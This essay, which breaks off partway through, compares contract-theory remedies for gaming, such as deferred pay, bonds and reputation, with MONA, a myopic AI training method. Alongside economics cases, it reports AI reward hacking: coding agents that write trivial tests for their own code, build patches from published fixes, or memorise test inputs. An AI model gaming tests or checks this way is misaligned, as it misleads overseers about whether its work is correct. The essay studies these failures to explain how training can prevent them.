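# Long-horizon contracts and myopic optimization as opposite remedies for gaming

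## What are the two remedies, and what does "horizon" mean in each?

When people cannot fully observe work they delegate, they usually reward a performance measure, a stand-in for what they want, such as sales, exam results or the number of loans signed. Economists call the party that wants the work done the principal and the party that does it the agent. The agent can be a person, a firm or an AI system. Gaming means raising the measure in ways the principal would reject if it understood them. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

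Two fields have proposed opposite changes to how time enters an agent's incentives. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to build incentives into agreements, often recommends a longer view. The principal holds back part of the pay until it has seen how the work turned out (deferred pay), or relies on the agent's wish to protect its reputation. Some AI safety researchers recommend a shorter view. Their main example is myopic (short-sighted) optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, a training method developed at Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, *MONA*, 2025). Under MONA, an action earns credit only from its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will turn out to be.

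### A loan officer and a coding agent

A loan officer whose bonus depends on how much she lends can raise this month's bonus by approving a doubtful application. The borrower may keep up the payments for one to three years before defaulting, and by then the officer has spent the bonus.

*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) analyses a 2005 pilot of something close to this at a large American bank. The bank moved about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus score came from the dollar amount lent, a quarter from the number of loans and a quarter from the speed of the decision. Management hoped the officers would find new customers, but applications neither grew in number nor improved in quality. Instead, the officers approved about 31% more loans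 and made them about 15% larger. On paper the approved borrowers looked as sound as before, yet the default rate rose by 24%. Agarwal and Ben-David infer that the officers had started to ignore unfavourable soft information, such as impressions from an interview that a credit score doesn't capture.

The bank did check loans at the time of approval, and an officer lost the bonus if reviewers found more than 5% of her approvals unsatisfactory. Defaults rose anyway. The scheme ended only after risk managers, who followed the loans month by month, saw more defaults than they had expected and advised management early in 2006 to drop the bonus. The study counts only loans that fell at least 90 days behind within a year. The loans ran for five years, so it leaves out any later failures. If the bank had held the bonus back until it knew who was repaying, those defaults would have reduced the officer's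 bonus.

An AI coding agent might receive a programming problem in plain English, write tests that specify what a correct program must do, and then write the program. A grader checks that the tests are valid, but most of the reward depends on whether the program passes them. Developers do train models in roughly this position. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method for training one model to write both code and the tests for it. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Code-A1* that such a model may collude with itself by writing trivial tests if it can see the code while writing them. Earlier research had identified this danger. To avoid it, they train two separate models with opposed rewards.

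Suppose the trainer does what the bank should have done, and judges the tests by how the whole job turns out. The program passes every test, but the agent wrote those tests, and the surest way to get a perfect score is to make them easy. Agents trained this way learned to do that in the MONA experiments. Waiting for the outcome gave the bank better evidence about its loan officers, but here it gives the trainer a perfect score for a bad program.

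### How training assigns credit

The coding agent need not intend any of this. Its habits come from reinforcement learning (RL), a way of training a system by trial and reward. The rule by which the system chooses its actions is its policy. In a language model, the policy amounts to a probability for each possible next piece of text. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and it consists of steps; Farquhar and colleagues count a step as ending when the system gets a reward or a response from its surroundings that it could react to. A reward is a number attached to a step. The return from step *i* is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, often with later rewards scaled down:

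r<sub>i</sub> + γ r<sub>i+1</sub> + γ² r<sub>i+2</sub> + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward one period later.

Training then makes actions with good returns more probable. In the version Wang and colleagues use, the model writes eight answers to the same question. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then adjusts the model so that every word fragment in an above-average answer becomes more likely and every one in a below-average answer becomes less likely. The trainer doesn't work out which parts of a good answer deserve credit, so it reinforces all of them, including any that earned the reward by a trick.

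Ordinary RL credits each action with all the reward that follows it in the episode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader who checks only validity gives the coding agent 0.9 for either an easy or a thorough set of tests. The program then scores 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. With γ at 1, ordinary RL credits the easy tests with 1.9 and the thorough tests with 1.5, so easy tests become more common with each round of training. If the trainer counts only the immediate reward, both sets get 0.9, and training favours neither. For training to favour thorough tests, the grader has to look ahead and mark them higher because they will be more useful later, which is the role of approval in MONA.

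The easy tests are an example of multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues use the term for a strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high return. Easy tests earn nothing extra until there is a program to pass them, and a shoddy program fails unless the tests are easy. Single-step reward hacking is one undesired action that earns a high reward by itself. A chatbot does this when it tells users what they want to hear, and the coding agent does it if it writes a program that lists the expected answers instead of computing them. MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. They expect a bad single action to be easier to spot and usually less dangerous than a bad plan.

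Which label applies can depend on what the trainer counts as a step. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's account of training a recent model, reports that coding agents fixing a bug sometimes obtained the published fix and built their patch from it. If every command is a step, finding the fix and using it are separate steps that earn reward only together, but if the whole session is one step, they are a single bad action, and shortening the horizon won't prevent it.

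### Four things called a horizon

Both literatures talk about long and short horizons, and they use the word for at least four different things.

One is the agent's patience, or how much the agent values money later compared with money now. Economists normally treat it as a fact about the agent. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2019) assumes that the agent discounts the future more heavily than the principal does. Delay is therefore expensive, because a bonus paid in three years has to be bigger to motivate the agent as much as one paid today.

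The payment date is easy to confuse with the measurement date, which is when the principal collects the evidence it uses to judge an action. Deferring pay usually moves both, since a principal has little reason to delay a bonus unless it expects to learn something in the meantime. Cole, Kanz and Klapper separated the two in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*. They had Indian loan officers assess real applications that a bank had already processed, so the researchers knew which loans had gone bad. They paid some officers immediately and others three months later, on the same evidence. The delay provided no new information, and it reduced the officers' screening effort by 5% to 14%. It also reduced the harm from volume-based bonuses, which fits the idea that delaying a payment weakens whatever incentive it carries, good or bad.

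So deferred pay can improve on prompt pay for good work only because performance is measured later. Inderst and Opp take this view in their model, where the timing of pay determines what the principal can know when it pays. A single signal, such as a share price, may get noisier over time, but the full history of signals never becomes less informative. The best date for the bonus balances the gain in information against the cost of the agent's impatience.

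In AI training, the optimization horizon is how far ahead rewards count when training adjusts the probability of an action. Ordinary RL sets it to the rest of the episode, and MONA sets it to a single step. The trainer can shorten it by lowering the discount factor γ or by cutting off rewards past a certain point. The trainer chooses γ, so it doesn't describe a preference the agent already had, even though it has the same place in the formula as an economist's measure of patience.

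| Sense of "horizon" | Under deferred pay | Under MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's patience | Taken as given; sets the cost of waiting | Does not enter the training rule |
| Date of payment | Later | Makes no difference; scoring an action may take weeks |
| Measurement date | After results come in | Before the action's later results can count |
| Optimization horizon | No direct equivalent; the employee decides how far ahead to look | One step |

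A system trained with a short optimization horizon can be far-sighted. Developers train language models to predict one word fragment at a time, and the models still write coherent paragraphs. In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two sources of foresight. An agent acquires "foresight-via-optimization" when training passes later rewards back to earlier actions. "Foresight-via-reward" comes from an evaluator who thinks about the future before scoring the action. MONA keeps only the evaluator's foresight. The evaluator may consult a prediction market or commission a research project, but may not check what actually happened.

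Software researchers use "horizon" in yet another sense, calling a large task "long-horizon". *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming jobs, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked features separately, while a hidden set checked the same features in combination. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever the size of the job, but the gap between visible and hidden scores, measured at the 90th percentile of runs, widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The data fit this trend only loosely, and I would not read the whole gap as gaming, since a weak model may fail to make the parts work together.

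Some of it was plainly gaming. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. Task length is independent of the optimization horizon, because a trainer can assign credit one step at a time even when the task takes thousands of steps.

### The disagreement that remains

Clarifying the vocabulary removes part of the conflict, because an employer who defers a bonus and a trainer who uses MONA are adjusting different things. A loan officer's payment date has no bearing on how anyone should set γ. But the two remedies still conflict in how they treat later results. Deferred pay works because the agent knows, when she makes her choice, that later results will change what she earns, whereas MONA works because later results cannot change the credit for an action.

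Each remedy looks unpromising when applied to the other's problem. If the bank paid its loan officers at signing, based on a reviewer's opinion of each file, it would be relying on the same sort of check as its 5% rule, which did not prevent the extra defaults. Judging the coding agent's tests by the final score would be ordinary RL, which produced the easy tests.

Late evidence can be useful for judging machines as well as people. The hidden tests in SpecBench were late evidence about coding agents, and they revealed failures that the visible tests had missed. The agents did not write those tests. Similarly, the loan officers did not monitor loans after approval, which was the risk department's job, and in Inderst and Opp's model the agent acts only once, at the start, so it cannot interfere with the signals later. An agent that writes its own tests can interfere with the evidence. Its trainer,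 however, can choose how far ahead rewards count, whereas a bank has to work with however far ahead its loan officers happen to look.

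## Why does contract theory pay agents later?

The New England bank could read a loan officer's files, but it could not see how carefully she had questioned a borrower. Economists call this moral hazard. It arises when one party can change the odds of a good result through actions the other can't observe, and someone else bears part of the loss if the result is bad. In the classic example, a householder fully insured against burglary has less reason to lock the windows.

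A principal who sees only the result of an agent's work can't pay directly for the right action and has to tie pay to the result, so the agent's income depends partly on luck. Most people dislike that risk and won't accept it without higher average pay, so the principal bears the cost. Better evidence about the action lowers this cost, and such evidence often arrives late.

### Which evidence should count

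Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when an extra piece of information is worth writing into a contract. Suppose the principal already sees a result x and could also see a signal y. His answer, which economists now call the informativeness principle, is that y is worth using exactly when it adds something about the agent's action that x does not already reveal. In symbols, y is worthless if the joint probability of x and y given the action a splits into two parts,

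f(x, y | a) = g(x | a) · h(y | x),

with the action appearing only in the first. Once the principal knows x, every value of y is then equally likely whatever the agent did.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), uses burglary insurance as an example of a worthless signal. If precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much damage he does, the size of the loss gives the insurer no information about the precautions. The insurer should then charge a fixed deductible after any break-in and cover the rest of the loss, however large. The 1979 article has an example of a useful signal. A repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run, but the machine can also stop because of a part he doesn't look after. If the principal can find out which part failed, it should pay him more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control.

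Holmström proved that even a very noisy signal can do more good than harm. The noise adds randomness to the pay of someone who dislikes risk, but if the principal gives the signal a small enough weight, the added risk is negligible next to the gain in incentive. Even casual supervision therefore has some value, provided the information costs nothing to collect and administer. The proof does not show how large that value is. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb find that the gain from more precise measurement falls towards zero as the agency problem weakens.

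The same theory describes how pay should respond to evidence. Let the agent choose between high and low effort, and let f<sub>H</sub>(x) and f<sub>L</sub>(x) be the probabilities of a result x under each. In the version in Holmström's lecture, the best pay s for each result satisfies

1/u′(s) = λ + μ (1 − f<sub>L</sub>(x)/f<sub>H</sub>(x)).

Here u′(s) is the value to the agent of one more dollar, which falls as pay rises, and λ and μ are positive constants. The left side therefore rises with pay, so pay rises with the bracket on the right, which measures how strongly the result points to high effort. Suppose 5% of a careful officer's loans default and 20% of a careless officer's do. The bracket is then about 0.16 for a repaid loan and −3 for a default. A default should lower pay much more than a repayment raises it, because a default is much stronger evidence about whether the officer was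 careful.

Holmström points out an oddity in this result. The principal in the model already knows the agent will choose high effort, because the contract makes that worthwhile. It must still pay as if it were inferring effort from the outcome, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to make the effort.

The principle applies no matter when a signal arrives, so Holmström concludes that pay should depend on late information whenever it is valuable. He thinks companies were clearly wrong in the 1990s to let executives sell their stock options so quickly, and that vesting periods, the time before an executive fully owns an award, may still be too short.

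### Borrowing from next year's earnings

Early evidence is often incomplete, and this is a bigger problem when the agent can improve early results at the expense of later ones. Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) models managers who do this to impress the stock market. They might cut spending on client service that would have built loyalty, or charge high prices when lower ones would win customers. Investors can see a new factory, but they can't easily separate these less visible investments from ordinary running costs, so cutting them makes the firm appear to be having a good year.

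In Stein's model a firm's underlying earnings have a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a passing part, which is noise. Investors see only the total, so they treat a good year as partly a sign of good years to come. Let α be the amount by which an extra dollar of earnings raises their forecast for each future year. At a discount rate r, that dollar raises the share price by α/r. Managers sell a fraction π of their shares at the current price and keep the rest. They can add b dollars to this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, and the cost of each further dollar goes up as they borrow more. They stop when the last dollar costs next year's earnings

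c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r).

If managers sell no shares (π = 0), the limit is 1 + r, which is also best for the firm. To show how quickly the distortion grows when they do sell, suppose that r is 10%, α is 0.2 and managers sell a tenth of their shares (all made-up values). An extra dollar of earnings then raises the share price by two dollars, and managers will sacrifice up to $1.47 next year to report it, although the efficient limit is $1.10. They turn down any hidden investment that returns less than 47%.

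The investors understand the managers' incentives, so they work out how much borrowing to expect and subtract it from the reported figure. On average the managers gain nothing, but they can't stop, because if one firm reported its true earnings, investors would still subtract the usual amount and the firm would look worse than it was. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better by cooperating but neither can trust the other to do so.

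Stein's model shows that managers can have reason to inflate earnings even when they can't systematically fool an efficient market, which many academic economists at the time denied. It also shows that share prices can rise when firms announce new investment even if managers invest too little. Managers who reject everything below a 47% return will announce only excellent projects, and investors should welcome those. Defenders of the stock market had cited the tendency of prices to rise after such announcements as evidence that managers had no reason to underinvest.

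Stein describes one case that fits his account, though a single company can't prove it. Analog Devices, a semiconductor manufacturer, financed small technology firms through a venture subsidiary, and for some years their losses stayed out of its income statement. In 1985 a change in accounting standards brought those losses into Analog's reported earnings. The subsidiary invested $9.7 million in 1984, but only $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987. Analog's spending on its own research kept growing over the same period.

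The remedy is to lower π. A manager who must keep her shares until next year's earnings come out will then lose whatever she gained by borrowing from those earnings. Stein cites Laffont and Tirole's conclusion that managers need a stake in the firm for several periods, until the returns on investment show up in earnings. The pressure is weaker where α is close to zero because current earnings are a poor guide to future earnings, as at a start-up whose main product doesn't exist yet.

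### Pay as a bond

A principal can have a reason to pay late even if it learns nothing by waiting. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered officials who might take bribes. *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), a set of study notes, describes their model as a two-period game in which the government chooses a wage for each period. Suppose an official can take a bribe worth b, with probability p of being caught and dismissed. If dismissal would cost him P in future pay above what he could earn elsewhere, he does better to refuse when pP is greater than b. For a $1,000 bribe with a 5% risk of detection, P must be more than $20,000.

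Such high wages are expensive, but the government can recover the money by charging an entrance fee for the job. The official in effect posts a bond at the start and earns it back by staying honest.

Edward Lazear applied similar reasoning to ordinary careers in 1979. Balan's working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission describes the theory as an implicit contract for workplaces where monitoring is costly. Young workers earn less than they produce and older workers earn more, so a worker who loses the job for shirking also loses the better-paid years later. The early underpayment serves as the bond, so the worker never hands over any cash.

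Under deferred pay, older workers earn more than they produce, so they will want to stay longer than is efficient. Lazear argued that mandatory retirement was part of the same contract. Balan argues that firms and young workers largely stopped making these contracts once US law banned mandatory retirement.

Taken to its limit, the logic of bonds implies, implausibly, that firms don't need to spend anything on monitoring. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) opens with a simple model in which a firm that spends nothing on monitoring still catches a shirker with some small probability p. A bond worth 1/p times the gain from shirking is then enough to deter it. If p is 2%, the worker posts a bond worth 50 times what she could gain, and the firm pays the going wage and needs no supervision. But bonds paid up front were rare, and in 1983 about 7% of US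 private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, even on a narrow definition.

Dickens and colleagues asked why bonds stay small. Workers may lack the cash for a large bond, but that doesn't explain why firms don't take what cash workers have. Employers might also abuse the bond, since a firm that holds one profits by accusing the worker of shirking. Promising to give forfeited bonds to charity doesn't solve this, because the employer can still threaten to forfeit the bond unless the worker accepts a lower wage. Dickens and colleagues concluded that this temptation limits the size of bonds, but that most employers probably don't reach that limit. They put more weight on laws that restrict penalty clauses and on the damage that harsh punishment does to morale. Lang starts from the same puzzle and argues that economists should treat bonds as costly, because firms would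 have no reason to monitor for shirking if bonds were free.

A bond increases what the agent loses if she is caught, without increasing her chance of being caught. It can discourage every offence she might commit until the money is released. A reputation has a similar effect when customers would leave an agent they caught cheating.

### Waiting for better evidence

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp isolate the value of late evidence by removing the repeated temptations that make a bond useful. Their agent chooses once, at the start, between a diligent action and a careless one that takes less effort. Signals such as defaults or annual reviews then arrive over time. The principal can commit to any schedule of bonuses that depends on those signals, but it can't fine the agent. In the basic version, neither side minds risk, and the agent is more impatient than the principal.

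The bracket from Holmström's formula, applied to the whole record so far, measures the evidence. It equals 1 − p<sub>L</sub>/p<sub>H</sub>, where p<sub>H</sub> is the probability of that record if the agent was diligent and p<sub>L</sub> is the probability if the agent was careless. A score of 0 means the record is equally likely either way, and a score of 1 means a careless agent could not have produced it.

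If the agent is diligent, today's score equals the average of the scores that may follow it, which makes the score a martingale. The scores that may follow today's highest possible score average out to it, so either they all equal it or at least one is higher. The highest possible score can therefore stay level or rise over time, but it can't fall. Hoffmann and colleagues call this highest score informativeness, I(t).

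In one of the paper's examples, the diligent action is a long-term project that looks worse at first. The short-term action succeeds half the time in every period. In the paper's illustrations, the long-term action succeeds a third of the time in the first period and five-ninths of the time in the second. After one period, the strongest evidence of diligence is a failure, which scores 0.25. After two, it is a failure followed by a success, which scores 0.325. Paying for success after one period would therefore reward the short-term action.

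When nobody minds risk, the best contract pays a bonus only for the most favourable record and nothing for any other. A dollar of expected bonus costs the principal the same whichever record triggers it, but the incentive it creates is proportional to the score, so the principal gets the most for its money by putting all of it on the best one. It then has to choose when to pay. If d is the gap between the two discount rates, the best date is the one at which

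e<sup>−dt</sup> · I(t)

is highest. The principal should keep waiting as long as informativeness is growing by a larger percentage each year than the cost of the agent's impatience, and pay once the two growth rates are equal.

This rule gives a single payment date, and it applies when the agent's other options are poor. If the agent has a good offer elsewhere, the principal must offer a larger package just to keep the agent. The agent then has more to lose, so weaker evidence is enough to motivate them and the principal can pay sooner.

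When the agent is well paid, the principal may want two payment dates but never needs more. Two dates help when information comes in bursts. Suppose a researcher's work is reviewed after one year and a patent office accepts or rejects it after five. A bonus in year three would make the researcher wait two extra years for no new evidence. The principal can do better by paying part after the review, mainly to make the job attractive, and the rest after the patent decision, mainly to provide the incentive. Splitting the pay between those two dates can produce any average level of evidence between them, and adding a third date wouldn't lower the cost.

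A contract that pays only for a perfect record would be harsh for a real person. When Hoffmann and colleagues model the agent as risk-averse, the principal spreads payments over many dates and also rewards records that are good but not the best. The agent needs stronger evidence to earn the same amount at a later date. They see a similar pattern in private equity, where fund managers often must clear a rising hurdle before they share in the profits.

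The principal also has to commit to paying later. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp note in an earlier version of their paper that the two sides would otherwise want to renegotiate. Once the work is done, the impatient agent would accept a smaller sum today instead of a larger one later, and the principal would save money by offering it. But an agent who expects this early settlement has little reason to care about evidence that arrives later.

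### A worked example

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much the payment date can matter. It fits the model of Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp but does not come from their paper.

Diligence costs the agent c. Diligent work never fails, while careless work fails at a constant rate of L a year, so the chance that careless work has not failed after T years is e<sup>−LT</sup>. The principal pays a bonus at T if it has seen no failure, and otherwise pays nothing. The agent's discount rate exceeds the principal's by d.

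Let V be what the bonus is worth to the agent today if she is certain to receive it. A diligent agent ends up with V − c and a careless one with V·e<sup>−LT</sup> on average. Diligence is the better choice if V(1 − e<sup>−LT</sup>) is at least c, so the smallest sufficient V is c/(1 − e<sup>−LT</sup>). The principal discounts the future less steeply, and in its own accounts the same payment costs e<sup>dT</sup> times as much. The cheapest sufficient bonus therefore costs it

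c · e<sup>dT</sup> / (1 − e<sup>−LT</sup>).

Waiting longer raises the top of the fraction, because the agent wants compensation for the delay. It also raises the bottom, because a careless agent becomes less likely to get away with it. The cost is lowest at

T = ln(1 + L/d) / L.

With L at 0.3 and d at 0.05, the best date is about 6.5 years.

| Bonus date | Chance that a careless agent still has a clean record | Cost to the principal |
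|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 74% | 4.06c |
| 3 years | 41% | 1.96c |
| 6.5 years | 14% | 1.61c |
| 10 years | 5% | 1.74c |
| 15 years | 1% | 2.14c |

After one year the principal has learned little. A careless agent would still collect the bonus three times out of four, so it has to be very large for the one-in-four chance of losing it to motivate her. A diligent agent values that bonus at 3.86c, almost four times her cost of effort, c. If the bonus is paid after 6.5 years, she values it at only 1.17c, although it costs the principal 1.61c. The difference of about 0.45c is lost because the agent is impatient and has to wait.

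The cost changes little near the best payment date. A principal that pays after three or ten years loses something, but far less than one that pays after a single year, so the exact date matters less than avoiding a very early one.

These costs apply if the agent's best alternative is worth no more than c/6 to her. If it is worth c instead, the principal has to offer her 2c in value to get her to take the job. Because she then has that much to lose, the principal can pay her after 2.3 years, at a cost of about 2.24c.

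The formula also implicitly assumes that the record of failures stays accurate. An employer could falsify it by inventing a failure to avoid paying the bonus, and an agent could hide failures. Suppose a careless agent can hide five out of every six failures at no cost to herself. Her rate of recorded failures falls from 0.3 to 0.05 a year, so she has a 72% chance of a clean record after 6.5 years. Carelessness costs her about 0.32c in expected bonus and saves her c in effort, so she chooses it. An employer who knew about the hiding could restore her incentive to be careful by waiting almost 14 years and paying 4c, but only if the extra years did not give her more opportunities to tamper with the record.

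## When does a long relationship keep an agent honest, and when does it backfire?

An agent with a good job may behave well without a bond or a deferred bonus, simply because cheating would cost it the job. Suppose a supplier earns s more each month from one customer than it could earn elsewhere. Economists call this extra income a rent. The supplier can make a one-time gain g by cutting corners, but the customer will notice and never come back. If δ is the supplier's discount factor, the lost rents are worth

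δs + δ²s + δ³s + … = s × δ/(1 − δ).

Honesty is the better choice if g is no larger than the discounted value of the future rents. If g is 5 and s is 1, δ has to be at least 5/6. A supplier with a δ of 0.9 values the future rents at 9 and stays honest, while one with a δ of 0.8 values them at 4 and cheats.

The same δ also has to reflect the risk that the relationship ends for some other reason. If the supplier weights next month's income at 0.95 but sees a 15% chance each month that the customer will move away, the effective δ is about 0.81, which is too low to keep the supplier honest. The chance of being caught matters too, as it did for Becker and Stigler's official. If the customer notices only half of all cheating, δ has to be at least 10/11.

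It also matters whether both sides know when the relationship will end. A textbook chapter, *Reputation and Repeated Games*, works through a prisoner's dilemma in which two players can stay silent or blame each other. In the last round, neither player has future rounds to consider, so each blames the other. Both can foresee this, so staying silent in the round before gains them nothing either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so in theory a hundred rounds with a known end produce no more cooperation than one.

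### Promises that no court can enforce

A bank might promise a loan officer a bonus if her manager thinks she has used good judgement. No court could settle whether she has, so the bank can refuse to pay. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, studies such agreements, which hold only because both sides want the relationship to continue.

The employer now faces the same temptation as the supplier. If keeping the officer's trust is worth 1 a month to the bank, and its δ is 5/6, it will break any promise of a bonus bigger than 5. The value of the relationship limits the bonus the bank can credibly promise, so a relationship worth little can support only weak incentives.

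Levin finds that the best relational contract under moral hazard has two levels of pay. If a principal can't credibly promise the single huge bonus for a perfect record in Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's model, it does better to pay the largest bonus it can whenever the results point towards effort, and the smallest whenever they don't.

Customers who buy only once have no future business to withdraw, but they can find out how a seller treated earlier customers. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, model one long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones. They call the strategy the long-lived player would choose if it could bind itself in advance the Stackelberg strategy. For a restaurant, it might be to cook well every night. If customers think there is some chance, however small, that the restaurant always does this,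 then as δ approaches 1, the restaurant earns at least about as much in any equilibrium as it would if it could bind itself.

The reason, as MIT's *Reputation Effects* (2024) explains, is that the restaurant can always cook well until customers come to expect it. Patience makes the slow early months affordable. Samuelson contrasts this with ordinary repeated games, where patience makes the threat of losing future business stronger. (Whether a trained policy can have a reputation at all is a separate question.)

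Moderate patience may not be enough to keep an agent honest. In a related game, Levine (2021) finds a trap in which a player with a bad reputation behaves dishonestly and so keeps the bad reputation. Very patient players escape it, but at intermediate levels of patience the trap is the only equilibrium.

### Why career incentives fade

In 1980 the economist Eugene Fama suggested that managers' concern for their standing in the labour market would often make explicit incentive contracts unnecessary. Holmström (1999) modelled this idea in *Managerial Incentive Problems* and found that it holds only under narrow assumptions.

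A manager's output in the model is the sum of talent, effort and luck. At first nobody, including the manager, knows her talent, and each year employers pay her what they expect her to produce. Extra effort raises this year's output, which makes her look more talented and raises her pay in later years. Like Stein's executives, she fools nobody on average but can't reduce her effort, because employers would mistake lower effort for lower talent.

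An extra dollar of output today raises her wage in a later year t by h<sub>ε</sub>/h<sub>t</sub>, where h<sub>ε</sub> is the precision (one divided by the variance) of one year's output as a sign of talent, and h<sub>t</sub> is the precision of everything employers know by year t. Since h<sub>t</sub> grows every year, each new result counts for less. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose employers start out knowing as much about her as they would learn from one year's output, so that the fraction is 1/t. For a 30-year career without discounting, the extra dollar brings in the following amounts.

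| Year in which she produces an extra dollar | Total added to her later pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | $2.99 |
| 10 | $1.07 |
| 20 | $0.40 |
| 29 | $0.03 |
| 30 | $0.00 |

It would be efficient for her to work until the last dollar of output takes a dollar's worth of effort. She works far too hard at first, about the right amount after ten years, and too little after that. Her effort declines partly because she has fewer years left to collect the rewards. But Holmström shows that effort falls towards zero even in a career that never ends, because employers eventually know her talent almost exactly. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some of the mathematics without qualitatively changing the results.

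The incentive lasts if the manager's talent keeps changing, since employers then always have more to learn about it. Effort settles at a steady level, but that level is efficient only if the manager doesn't discount the future.

Retirement is harder to fix. In *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism*, Tadelis (2001) examines whether owners near the end of their careers would keep working hard if they could sell the firm's good name. But the buyer may not look after it. Wolitzky's (2024) lecture notes, *Reputation in Markets*, describe a result of Mailath and Samuelson in which some incompetent newcomers buy excellent reputations and run them down.

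Career concerns fade, but a deeper problem is that they motivate a manager to raise her own market value, which may have little to do with the firm's profits. Holmström compares this to students who work hard for grades in a school that teaches them nothing useful. He also argues that career concerns can distort the risks managers take, and concludes that time "need not always be a blessing" for incentives.

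### The honest mechanic

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) gives an example in which concern for reputation destroys all the gains from trade. A mechanic serves a series of motorists, each of whom visits once. Every car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A motorist gains u from the right repair, loses w from the wrong one, and gets nothing if she stays away, where w is larger than u.

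Most mechanics in the model are good, meaning they gain and lose exactly what the customer does and so have no wish to cheat. A few are bad and replace the engine every time. Motorists can see which repairs a mechanic has done, but not whether the cars needed them.

Suppose u is 1, w is 2, and 1% of mechanics are bad. A good mechanic who is short-sighted does the right repair every time. Each time he replaces an engine, the odds that he is bad double, because a bad mechanic always replaces the engine and a good one does so half the time. A single tune-up proves that he is good. Motorists stop coming once the probability that he is bad passes two-thirds, which takes eight engine replacements in a row from the start. A good mechanic has a 1 in 256 chance of such a run. Otherwise he keeps his customers permanently, and they get the repairs they need.

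Now let the mechanic care about the future. He has replaced seven engines in a row, and the eighth car also needs one. If he fits it he earns 1 today and never works again. If he does a useless tune-up he loses 2 today, but he has proved that he is good and will earn 1 from every later customer. The tune-up costs him 3 compared with the honest repair, so it is worth doing if

3 ≤ 1 × δ/(1 − δ),

or δ is at least 3/4. In general the cutoff is (u + w)/(2u + w). This is the condition that kept the supplier honest, with the sacrifice and the reward in the same places. Here it leads an honest mechanic to do the wrong repair.

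The eighth motorist can work out that a good mechanic will give her a tune-up whatever the car needs and that a bad one will give her an engine. Either way she has an even chance of the wrong repair and loses half a unit on average, so she stays away. Seven engines in a row now end the business, so the mechanic has to avoid the seventh. Then six are enough, and so on back to the first motorist, who also stays away. Wolitzky proves that if δ is above the cutoff and motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, nobody ever hires this mechanic. Without that assumption, a good mechanic may get some work, but his payoff still falls to zero as δ approaches 1.

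The useless tune-up resembles multi-step reward hacking, and shortening the mechanic's horizon would prevent it, but only because his immediate payoff already matches the customer's. The New England loan officers, by contrast, were paid for volume, so an officer who thought only about this month would have approved even more bad loans.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) examines how far the mechanic's case extends. It finds two main requirements for reputation to backfire. Customers must be free to stay away, and anything the agent does to attract them must have some chance of looking like bad behaviour. Doctors and stockbrokers can fit this description, since an honest doctor sometimes has to recommend expensive surgery. Letting later customers see how the repairs turned out doesn't solve the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate.

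Trade can survive if motorists think it likely enough that the mechanic would never do a useless tune-up, on principle. With the numbers above, a probability of more than a third guarantees that they hire him. Ely and Välimäki also find that long-lived customers can avoid the collapse. A taxi company that will need repairs for years can gain from finding out whether a mechanic is honest, even if that means getting a bad repair, whereas if a passing motorist finds out, only other customers benefit.

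Forgetting old repairs is a limited remedy. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* considers motorists who see only recent repairs. If they see very few, the mechanic has no reason to do useless tune-ups, but the record is too short to help them decide whether to hire him. If they see many, the collapse returns. In *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting*, Deb, Pai and Mitchell find that experts who want to stay in their jobs can also face reputational incentives that are too strong, and they discuss what this implies for term limits.

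### When the evaluator is part of the long relationship

A long relationship can support a corrupt bargain as easily as an honest one. A firm that bribes an inspector can't sue if he takes the money and does nothing, but it can stop paying him, and that threat is stronger if the two will meet again. The public relies on the inspector's judgement, so it would be better off if they didn't meet again.

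In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff regularly in posts at risk of corruption. Abbink tested the idea in a laboratory in Bonn and reported the results in a working paper, *Staff Rotation* (1999), and later in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004).

Each student played either a firm or a public official for 30 rounds. The instructions used neutral language and never mentioned bribery. In each round the firm could offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency, after paying a fee of 2. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount. She then made one of two decisions. The honest one gave each player 36 talers, before any bribe. The other gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

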